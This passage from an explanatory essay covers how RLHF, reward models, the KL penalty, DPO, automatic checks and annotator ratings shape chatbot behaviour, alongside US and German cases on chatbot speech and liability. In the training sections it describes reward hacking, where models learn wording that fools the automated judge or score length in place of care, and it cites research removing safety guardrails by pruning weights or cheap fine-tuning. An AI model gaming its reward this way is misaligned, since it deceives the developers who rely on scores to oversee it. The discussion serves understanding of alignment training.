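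Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, partly because of the doubts Barrett had raised in *Moody*. She left that question open, although the ruling is often reported as a finding that chatbots have no free-speech rights. She let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, treating the app as a product for that purpose. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

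Two days before that ruling, a Georgia state court decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case brought by radio host Mark Walters after ChatGPT falsely named him as an embezzler. The court ruled for OpenAI because the statement carried no defamatory meaning in context, Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice (knowing or reckless falsehood), and he could recover no damages. Dobson Santiago observes that the court applied ordinary defamation rules, as if to a publisher, and did not address whether the output was speech.

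Navaroli wrote that American courts had still given no definitive guidance by July 2026. Some rulings that year dealt only with procedure. In April, for example, a judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The speech question is also at issue in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

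Navaroli reports that a German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for false information in the AI Overviews that appear above its search results. The court did so even though it described the text as the result of an algorithm and not the expression of anyone's conviction.

### Steering without authorship

Authorship concerns particular expression, while AI safety mostly concerns tendencies. A little arithmetic shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about chest pain, and let S be the set of all answers that tell the user to see a doctor. The chance of getting an answer of that kind is the sum of the chances of every answer in the set:

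P(S) = Σ P(y), for every answer y in S.

Suppose feedback training raises P(S) from 60% to 98%. The developer now has a great deal of control over whether the chatbot recommends a doctor, but very little over the exact wording of its answer. If each word in a particular 100-word answer has a 50% chance of following the ones before it, the chance of that exact answer is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹.

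Real models often assign the next word a much higher probability than that, particularly in short stock replies. If staff write a standard message for users in distress and the model repeats it word for word, the staff did determine the expression. Such cases are exceptions, and a developer can steer a model well without them.

Someone can also author a model's instructions without controlling its behaviour. Whoever wrote the instructions that led Grok to post hateful replies chose every word of those instructions, and could perhaps claim copyright in them, but did not get the behaviour that xAI wanted.

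So the analogy with authorship supports only the narrow point that the work a developer put into a model does not prove that the developer determined a given answer. Henderson and Lemley's argument does not imply that annotators and engineers have little influence.

Product liability is a closer legal parallel to oversight. In many US states, someone who alleges a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. This test is counterfactual, like the definition of influence. It also applies to how a product tends to behave, so the designer need not have foreseen the particular accident.

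This approach is hard to apply to chatbots, as Dobson Santiago acknowledges. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is the language itself. A rule against that design is therefore close to a rule against the speech.

### Claiming control and disclaiming it

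AI companies have reasons to describe their control differently on different occasions. In the terms of use that Henderson and Lemley collected, OpenAI and Anthropic assign to users whatever rights the company has in an output, "if any". Google's terms for Gemma, a model whose weights anyone can download, make users "solely responsible for Outputs". Yet OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use the service to develop competing models. In *Walters*, as Ballard Spahr (2024) recounts, OpenAI pointed to a warning in its terms that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable".

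Atkinson and colleagues think this undermines any free-speech claim. They argue that if the outputs are speech, all of them must be the company's speech. No large developer had claimed all its model's outputs as its own speech when they wrote, and Google expressly denied that Gemini's suggestions represent its views.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a company can rely on its users' right to listen, as Character Technologies did, without calling the words its own. A company can also have both rights and liabilities, just as a newspaper has free-speech protection for what it prints and can still lose a libel case over it. And a company can be liable for a text it doesn't own. In October 2025, a federal judge let authors proceed with claims that ChatGPT's outputs copied their books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights*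 (2025).

A developer contradicts itself only if its conflicting statements are about the same behaviour. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the Florida State case, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. OpenAI could also say, without contradiction, that it trains its models not to help with violence, because the first statement is about a user's intentions and the second is about a model's tendencies. A company would contradict itself if it presented its safety training to one court as an editorial judgement about how its chatbot talks to teenagers, then told another court that it had no say in how the chatbot talks to them.

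A disclaimer is also more believable where the developer's influence has ended. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights disabled its guardrails. Anyone who downloads Gemma can alter it in ways that Google cannot see or reverse. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, so it has less excuse for disclaiming the outputs. Even then, its safeguards may be fragile, since other researchers removed ChatGPT's for less than a dollar through OpenAI's customisation service.

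Effort does matter in a negligence claim, which depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. A developer can defend itself with records of its red-teaming and review, and a court may accept them even if the work changed nothing, as long as it was sensible to try. But the same records can help the claimant if testers reported a fault before release and the company did nothing about it, because their reports are evidence that it knew.

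## How does a human judgement change a trained model?

In RLHF, annotators' comparisons affect a chatbot only indirectly, through the reward model and the training that follows. Both steps involve choices that annotators never see, and some of those choices affect the result more than the number of comparisons does.

In an invented example, a chatbot has only two possible answers when users ask whether they can take ibuprofen. Answer A is yes, with the standard dose. Answer B is a question about what other medicines the person takes. Before feedback training, the chatbot gives A 99% of the time and B 1%. The developer shows both answers to annotators, and 88% prefer B.

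### From comparisons to a reward

To turn that 88% into a number that training can use, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that people's choices depend only on the gap between the two rewards. If d is B's reward minus A's, then

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Equal rewards predict an even split of votes. For an 88-to-12 split, the gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds, d = ln(88/12), or about 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that only this gap matters. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave every prediction unchanged, so the developer cannot learn from the comparisons whether either answer is good.

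To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number as a score. When annotators choose between two answers, A and B, each vote changes the gap between the two scores. The change is larger when the reward model rated the vote as less likely, so an annotator who votes as predicted has little influence. Suppose B scores 2 points higher than A, which means the reward model predicts that 88% of people will choose B. A vote for B then raises the gap by 0.12 of a full step, and a vote for A lowers it by 0.88. If 100 votes split as predicted, the 88 small increases and the 12 large decreases cancel (88 × 0.12 = 12 × 0.88), and the gap stays at 2.

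*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that developers often have only one vote for each comparison, so the reward model must estimate the strength of a preference from similar pairs. Generalising in this way lets a limited set of comparisons affect answers that nobody rated, but according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the data do not fully determine the reward model's scores outside the cases they cover. If every rejected answer was obviously bad, for instance, the reward model may learn crude preferences about format or refusals and nothing about subtle differences in truthfulness. Whoever chooses which answers to compare therefore also influences the trained model.

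### The penalty for changing

The training algorithm now uses the reward model to score the chatbot's own answers to many prompts, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without limits, the algorithm would exploit any mistake in the reward model. Lambert lists symptoms of training that has gone too far, including repeated text, switches between languages, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches extremely wrong answers.

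Developers guard against this with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Writing π for the chatbot's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's, training tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

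In the ibuprofen example, raising B's share from 1% to 97% would add about 1.9 to the expected reward, and the KL divergence would be about 4.3. At β = 1 the penalty exceeds the gain, so training won't go that far. At β = 0.25 the penalty is about 1.1, which is less than the gain.

The best possible trade-off has an exact formula, which appears both in Lambert's book and in Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*:

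π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. π*(y|x) is the probability that the ideally trained model answers x with y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. r(x,y) is the answer's reward, and exp is the exponential function, so equal increases in reward multiply the probability by equal factors. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by Z(x), its sum over all possible answers, gives the actual probabilities.

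The proof is short. For a given prompt, some rearranging turns the quantity that training maximises into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the chatbot's new probabilities. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the maximum occurs when π equals π*.

### The same votes at three settings

With two answers, Z(x) cancels, and B's new odds are its old odds multiplied by exp(d/β). The old odds are 1 to 99, and d is about 2.

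| β | B's odds multiply by | B's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 97% |

The annotators, their votes and their pay are the same in every row. An even split would have made d zero and left B at 1% at any β. Compared with that, the same votes add 6 percentage points at β = 1 and 96 at β = 0.25. At β = 10 they would raise B only from 1% to 1.2%, which users would never notice. The developer therefore controls how much the annotators' preference counts by setting β, although the annotators still decide which answer gains.

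A lower β gives more weight to the annotators' preferences but also to the reward model's errors, so it increases the annotators' influence without guaranteeing control. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) reports that 0.01 was the best of several values tested on a small model with half a billion weights. At 0.05 and 0.1 the penalty limited what the model could learn from the preference data, and at 0.001 the model strayed too far from the reference. These values aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because only the ratio of reward to β matters and rewards can be on any scale. Liu, Shi and Sun also warn that tuning the penalty can materially affect how the final model behaves.

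Actual training only approximates the ideal formula. Several training recipes also update the reference model along the way, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026). In the example, suppose the developer trains to the optimum at β = 1, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. B's share goes from 1% to 7%, then 36%, 80% and 97%. Four rounds at β = 1 give the same result as one round at β = 0.25, with no new votes. Readers can therefore infer little about the weight of human feedback from a published β unless the developer also says how often it reset the reference.

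### Ten times as many labels

If the 88% came from 100 votes, sampling error leaves the reward gap uncertain by about 0.6 either way, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 votes, the uncertainty falls to about 0.2, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

At β = 1, B's final share is between 4% and 12% under the first range and between 6% and 8% under the second. The developer has paid ten times as much to get roughly the same result more precisely. Halving β would have raised B's share to 36% at no cost.

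The formula does not include the number of votes, so under standard RLHF an estimated gap of 2 has the same effect on the chatbot whether it comes from ten votes or ten thousand. Chen and colleagues see the neglect of uncertainty as a major weakness of standard RLHF and describe methods that account for it.

Extra votes also can't remove an error that annotators share. If most of them prefer B because it sounds polite, a larger sample just measures that preference more precisely. New labels are probably more useful when they cover questions the old ones left out, though experiments are needed to show how much extra feedback helps in practice.

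### How much a comparison can tell

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. An annotator may spend twenty minutes checking a medical answer against the literature, but the training data contain only "B" unless the developer collects the annotator's reasons separately.

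Most votes convey less than a bit because they are partly predictable. One more vote carries about half a bit when 88% of people prefer B, and less than a tenth of a bit when 99% do. By the measure that Liu, Shi and Sun use, a vote on a pair that splits 99 to 1 gives the developer about a twenty-fifth as much information about the reward gap as a vote on an evenly split pair. Developers can therefore easily spend a lot on repeated labels for lopsided pairs without learning much.

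Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, explains why looking for pairs of answers that split annotators evenly can fail. An even split may mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way annotators didn't notice, such as avoiding a subtly misleading claim. In the second case, the votes are as unpredictable as coin tosses and contain no information about which answer is better.

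In Xing's model, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of annotators' attention. Half the attention requires about four times as many labels, and with no attention, no number is enough. If a developer halved the time allowed per comparison to collect twice as many on the same budget, and attention also fell by half, the larger set of labels would contain about half as much information as the original set.

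Attention that varies between pairs causes a stranger problem. One of Xing's examples has three answers, of which the first is truly best, the second is next and the third is worst. Converted into votes, with 100 for each pair, it looks roughly like this:

| Comparison | Votes for the better answer | Votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| First against second | 60 | 40 |
| First against third | 60 | 40 |
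| Second against third | 88 | 12 |

The majority picks the better answer in every comparison. But the second answer collects 128 votes in total against 120 for the first, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives the second answer the highest reward. The second answer leads because annotators found the third answer's faults easier to see when they compared it with the second. Training would then favour an answer that most annotators had rejected in a direct comparison with the best one. Adding votes in the same proportions wouldn't help, and the problem is separate from whether annotators are consistent with one another.

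### Learning a shortcut

A reward model can also predict votes correctly for the wrong reason. If annotators prefer careful answers, and careful answers in the dataset are usually longer, then a reward model that scores care and one that scores length would make nearly the same predictions on that dataset. Xing notes that annotators rely on features that are easy to check, such as length, fluency and confidence, and that researchers have documented reward models learning these surface patterns.

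The difference shows up once the chatbot starts training on the reward. The chatbot can produce long answers that aren't careful, which were rare among the answers annotators compared. A reward model that has learned to score length will rate them highly. The annotators influenced the chatbot, since different votes would have produced a different reward model, but they did not get the careful answers they wanted. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour, which limits both the damage and any real improvement.

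### Answers the model never gives

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states formally that training with this penalty redistributes probability among answers the reference model already allows.

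Language models give almost any text some probability, so a true zero is rare, but a very low probability has much the same effect in practice. If the chatbot had originally given answer B once in a billion times, training at β = 0.25 would raise that to about three in a million. The algorithm would probably never get even that far, because it learns from answers the chatbot produces during training, and B would be unlikely to come up.

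*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded models only for producing a particular quotation. The unmodified Qwen3-8B Base model never produced it, so it received no reward and learned nothing. Across the models tested, the starting probability of the quotation strongly affected whether training succeeded.

Researchers disagree about how far this limit extends. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that some argue reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities, while others find that it mostly sharpens existing ones. Part of the disagreement may come from grouping different methods under one name. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training with a strong penalty mostly reweights existing behaviour, whereas training that deliberately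 explores unlikely answers can create new abilities. Reweighting can still matter a great deal to users. If a chatbot now gives answer B 97% of the time, they would hardly care that it could always have given that answer.

People can also introduce a missing answer by writing it. If the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on examples of answer B, the chatbot will produce B often enough for feedback training to reward it. Writing good examples takes more work than comparing answers, but a few examples may introduce an answer that no number of comparisons could.

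### Skipping the reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. It uses the same mathematics. Rearranging the formula for π* gives each answer's reward in terms of how much its probability has changed:

r(x,y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when DPO compares two answers. The algorithm can then put these differences directly into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the chatbot until it predicts the votes. In the ibuprofen example, the ideal result is the same as the table's and depends on β in the same way.

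Training on human votes may also make a model more likely to give answers that no annotator has judged. DPO widens the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers, and Lambert reports that it often does so by lowering both probabilities, the rejected answer's more than the chosen one's. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and some researchers suspect that it goes to ones outside the training data.

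DPO doesn't require human votes either. Lambert notes that most popular DPO datasets now contain preferences from AI models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models, the developers took the chosen answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family. Choosing those two models replaced thousands of individual judgements.

### Writing the check

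In mathematics or coding, an automatic check can replace the reward model. Human influence then comes from the people who decide what the check accepts, which problems to include, and what else earns a reward. Lambert notes, for example, that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 added rewards for the right format and for not switching languages partway through.

These decisions can affect the model more than annotators' votes do. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, partly because a check is harder to exploit than a reward model. As β approaches zero in the formula, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers, so a single rule in the check can change the model's behaviour on every problem the rule applies to.

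Work on checks can also have no influence. The training algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all pass or all fail. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. An expert could spend a month writing excellent problems that the developer then discards because the model already solves them all.

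A check also rewards only what its designer thought to include. Suppose the developer of the ibuprofen chatbot replaced the annotators with a program that looks for the correct dose. Answer A would always pass, but Answer B would always fail because it asks a question and gives no dose. Training would then push Answer B from 1% towards zero, even though 88% of annotators preferred it.

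## Do annotators' ratings express preferences a model could follow?

In the ibuprofen example, 88% of annotators picked the answer with a question about other medicines, and those picks counted as preferences in the calculation. But annotators have to pick an answer even when they have no preference, and a careless click looks the same in the training data as a considered judgement.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers on some issues looked random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that something similar happens in RLHF. They say developers have put great effort into combining ratings but very little into checking whether the ratings express preferences at all.

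They place responses on a spectrum with four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no real preference. It carries no information about the annotator's values.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the annotator assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so new wording can produce a new answer.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator misreading the task.
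- A *genuine preference* holds steady over time and across wordings.

Constructed preferences still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable.

The main test is whether an annotator's ratings are consistent. A developer can show annotators the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, or compare ratings of different items that involve the same value. These checks don't detect differences in how annotators interpret the criteria. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass every check while rating different qualities.

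### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, researchers found 44 cases where an annotator had scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as artefacts. They judged the last one to be a genuine preference that hadn't settled yet.

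Random scores for greetings probably do little damage, because a model has little to learn from them. The Kanye West case is more worrying, since developers use ratings to decide when a chatbot should stay neutral. How common such cases are is hard to tell, because the researchers selected these 44 for their differing scores, and their broader counts of similar pairs vary widely. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs conflict, but in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 do.

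PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that can be used to test whether wording affects ratings. A single researcher judged that the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. Annotators scored both versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but in 17% of cases the scores were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader might see some difference between these two requests, but surely not enough to justify a 100-point gap.

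### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict by calculating a ratio for each PluriHarms annotator. They divided the variance of the person's scores within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means someone's scores on a theme vary about as much as their scores on unrelated prompts. Most annotators had ratios below 1, so their ratings had at least some structure.

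The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13.19 points on average. In the paper's abstract, this gap appears as a shift of over 13 points in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators. But if both halves rated equally many prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

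The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as "harmful". According to the appendix, compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% may combine those counts. Either way, with panels this small, a safety label can depend on which annotators are drawn.

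The ratio has a weakness as a measure of consistency: any spread in an annotator's scores within a theme counts as inconsistency. An annotator who scores every prompt about weapons at 95 gets a lower ratio than one who sensibly gives 20 to a question about the history of gunpowder and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions. This might partly explain why the "consistent" annotators look stricter, and a developer who filtered by this ratio could lose some careful annotators.

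All these results concern labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model, let alone a better chatbot. Their datasets contain scores, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons. An annotator in a generous mood may score both answers 20 points higher and still prefer the same one. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. *PluriHarms* (2026) notes that its annotators were all in the United States and rated English prompts, not model answers, so its results may not carry over to other settings.

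Checking ratings costs little compared with collecting them. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples, a developer pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250. Those repeats would be enough to find annotators who answer at random, but not a bias that all the annotators share.

### Noise and shared bias

Two pairs of reworded prompts in PluriHarms show the difference between random error and shared error. For a question about how to reverse-engineer an app, 22% of annotators scored the two wordings more than 30 points apart, but the group averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49, because the differences went in both directions. For the reactor prompts, 24% of annotators gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. More annotators would have reduced the random error in the app scores but would not have removed the 15-point gap for the reactor,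 which is a shared error if the two requests really are equivalent.

The same thing happens with votes. Suppose annotators compare a correct answer with a wrong one and vote independently. In one group, each person has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer. In the other, each person has only a 40% chance, because the wrong answer's more confident tone sways them.

| Number of annotators | Chance of a correct majority: 60% group | Chance of a correct majority: 40% group |
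|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Paying for 101 annotators instead of one makes the good group almost always right and the biased group almost always wrong. No one could tell from the level of agreement which group a developer had hired, because two randomly chosen members agree 52% of the time in both groups.

Lambert lists several biases of this shared kind. The opening of an answer can influence people's preferences too much, and annotators can favour answers that are long, heavily formatted or flattering. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct during training than flattery, partly because instructions to annotators seldom anticipate flattery. Someone who reliably prefers to be flattered has a genuine preference by Ghafouri and colleagues' standard, and a model could follow it easily, but consistency tests cannot show whether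 the model should.

Discarding bad work reduces noise but raises the cost of usable data. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a study of whether "they" is singular or plural in a given sentence, in which the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers. They still had to pay everyone, so the cost per 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students had looked more expensive than crowdworkers, but turned out to be cheaper at $68.75 per 100.

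### Annotators who ask an AI

Annotators may be using language models to produce some of the judgements they are paid for. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. Both figures are for writing. Annotators might use models less for rating, since clicking takes little effort anyway, or more, since a click contains no prose that could give them away.

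Researchers have started to guard against annotators using AI. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, told annotators not to use AI, blocked known AI browser agents, flagged anyone who copied a post's text, and included three attention checks in every 30 posts. The paper concedes that no such protocol can rule out AI use completely. An annotator could, for instance, photograph the screen with a phone.

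AI use matters most when many annotators consult the same model, because their mistakes are then no longer independent. If a third of the group that picks the correct answer 60% of the time starts passing on one chatbot's choice, correct votes fall to 40% on a question the chatbot gets wrong, and the group behaves like the biased one in the table. Correct votes rise to 73% on a question the chatbot gets right. The labels may well improve overall if the chatbot is good, but the developer is paying human rates for an AI's judgement and counting it as human oversight.

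### Whose judgement the ratings carry

Even careful annotators working alone may not be expressing their own views. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they tell the designers something the designers don't know, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. Under *authority*, they represent the public, and their decisions give the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

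OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, clearly used extension. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions about hard cases, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". By contrast, Anthropic's researchers that year mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them for agreement. The crowdworkers' own views therefore had more influence on the ratings, so it mattered more who they were. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that these annotators all lived in the United States, that 68% were white and that more than 70% had a university degree.

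Many projects lean towards extension, using annotators to apply the developer's own standards. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts but chose between answers using Meta's criteria, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers generally give annotators detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritise.

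Suppose the guidelines for the ibuprofen chatbot tell annotators to prefer answers that ask about other medicines. If the developer replaced every annotator with someone equally conscientious, about 88% would still choose the answer that asks. If it rewrote the guidelines to favour short, direct answers, the vote might reverse. Whoever wrote the guidelines therefore has most of the influence on this question, even though the annotators did all the rating. The annotators' own judgement counts for more in cases the guidelines don't cover.

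High agreement between annotators is a good sign if a company wants its policy applied consistently. It would be strange to demand agreement from people who are supposed to represent a divided public, and Coyne advises against using it as a quality check in that case. He also warns about companies that describe annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping the final say over what counts as a good answer. Responsibility for a harmful output can then seem to pass to the annotators, although the designers still hold most of it.

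Outsiders can rarely tell which description fits. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Without both, the public cannot check whether annotators followed their instructions or whether the model behaves as those instructions intended.

### Asking the public

Some developers have tried to give outsiders a say in the rules themselves. In 2023, Anthropic tried this with about 1,000 Americans in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. As Coyne describes it, a representative group chooses the principles, whereas the developer chooses them in ordinary constitutional AI. The participants do far less work than annotators but could have more influence, because one principle can affect thousands of comparisons.

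OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their choices, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer. They didn't read the Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, then looked for differences between its rankings and the participants'.

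People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is good news for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the public influenced the Spec, which was already written and would have been the same if nobody had answered the survey. Participants could influence the Spec only where they disagreed with the rankings, mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

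A researcher and a reasoning model separately turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new version refers to content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that the rule applies whatever the topic, politician or party.

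Participants had less success when they wanted something OpenAI considered risky. Many favoured allowing political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI did not adopt this because it could enable individual targeting on a huge scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already favoured that in principle, but put it off until it had done more work on safeguards.

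OpenAI had a reasonable case for caution, since participants had judged each prompt in isolation, without weighing wider effects such as mass political persuasion. But these examples suggest that OpenAI treated the public's views as evidence and made the decisions itself. It also acknowledges that it didn't take the final proposals back to the participants, so they never confirmed that the new wording was what they had meant.

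A model still has to learn to follow a new rule. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI said its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024 did. It attributed most of the improvement to better alignment rather than changes in the rules, and still saw significant room for growth.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later used the criteria from the same survey to predict people's choices between new answers. In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, about 75% of the time, because averaging many people's rankings removes some of the noise.

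Real disagreement remains among the participants' criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context, so no answer could satisfy both. Hitzig and colleagues therefore also produced a shorter list, with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which they say often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A model could follow the shorter list, but some of the people who helped write it had asked for the opposite of what it includes.

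## Does more human feedback give more control over behaviour?

A developer whose chatbot misbehaves can pay for more feedback. In experiments, this helps when the new feedback corrects something the model gets wrong and training gives the correction enough weight. Otherwise, a developer can collect several times as much data and see no improvement. Small amounts of data sometimes have large effects, including unwanted ones.

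### Five million extra prompts

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a ByteDance experiment that increased the number of training prompts from one million to six million. The first million covered mathematics, coding, creative writing and other tasks. During training, the model answered each prompt and an automated judge scored the answers. For many tasks, the judge was a model trained on human comparisons. The experiment changed the prompts but not the human labels, so an existing judge had more answers to score.

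Increasing the number of prompts from one million to six million made no difference to the overall test score of a model with about 25 billion weights. The score was 37.7 in both cases.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the judge's scores, which ran from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 meant an answer was as good as a reference answer. For reasoning tasks the reference was a correct solution, and for other tasks it was the best of several answers from the model before reinforcement learning. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The model had learned patterns of wording that raised the score without improving the answer. This is called *reward hacking*, and it was most common among the highest scores.

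They then added only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about half a million, to the original million. Together with a schedule that put coding and mathematics first, this raised the test score to 38.8. For a larger model, human evaluators gave the new version 67.6 overall, against 64.4 for the version trained on the original prompts. Keeping the lowest 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead made performance worse.

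That last result doesn't show that more data is harmful in itself, because the researchers had ranked the prompts, and going from 10% to 50% also added prompts on which the model could more easily fool the judge. A clean test of quantity would compare random samples of different sizes. The first comparison, of one million prompts with six million, is closer to that, and it found no difference. Neither comparison tested the effect of more human labels. A developer in ByteDance's position could truthfully say it had used six times as much RLHF data, even though the people whose comparisons trained the judge had contributed no more than before.

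### Labels where the AI is wrong

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft varied the human labels themselves, using two public collections of comparisons, one with about 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers and the other with about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. An AI model, such as GPT-4o, first chooses the better answer in every pair. The researchers train a reward model on those choices, then look for pairs where the reward model barely supports the label it learned from, or contradicts it. GPT-4o's mistakes tend to be concentrated in these pairs. The researchers replace the AI's labels with human ones on some of them, train a new reward model on the corrected data, and repeat the cycle.

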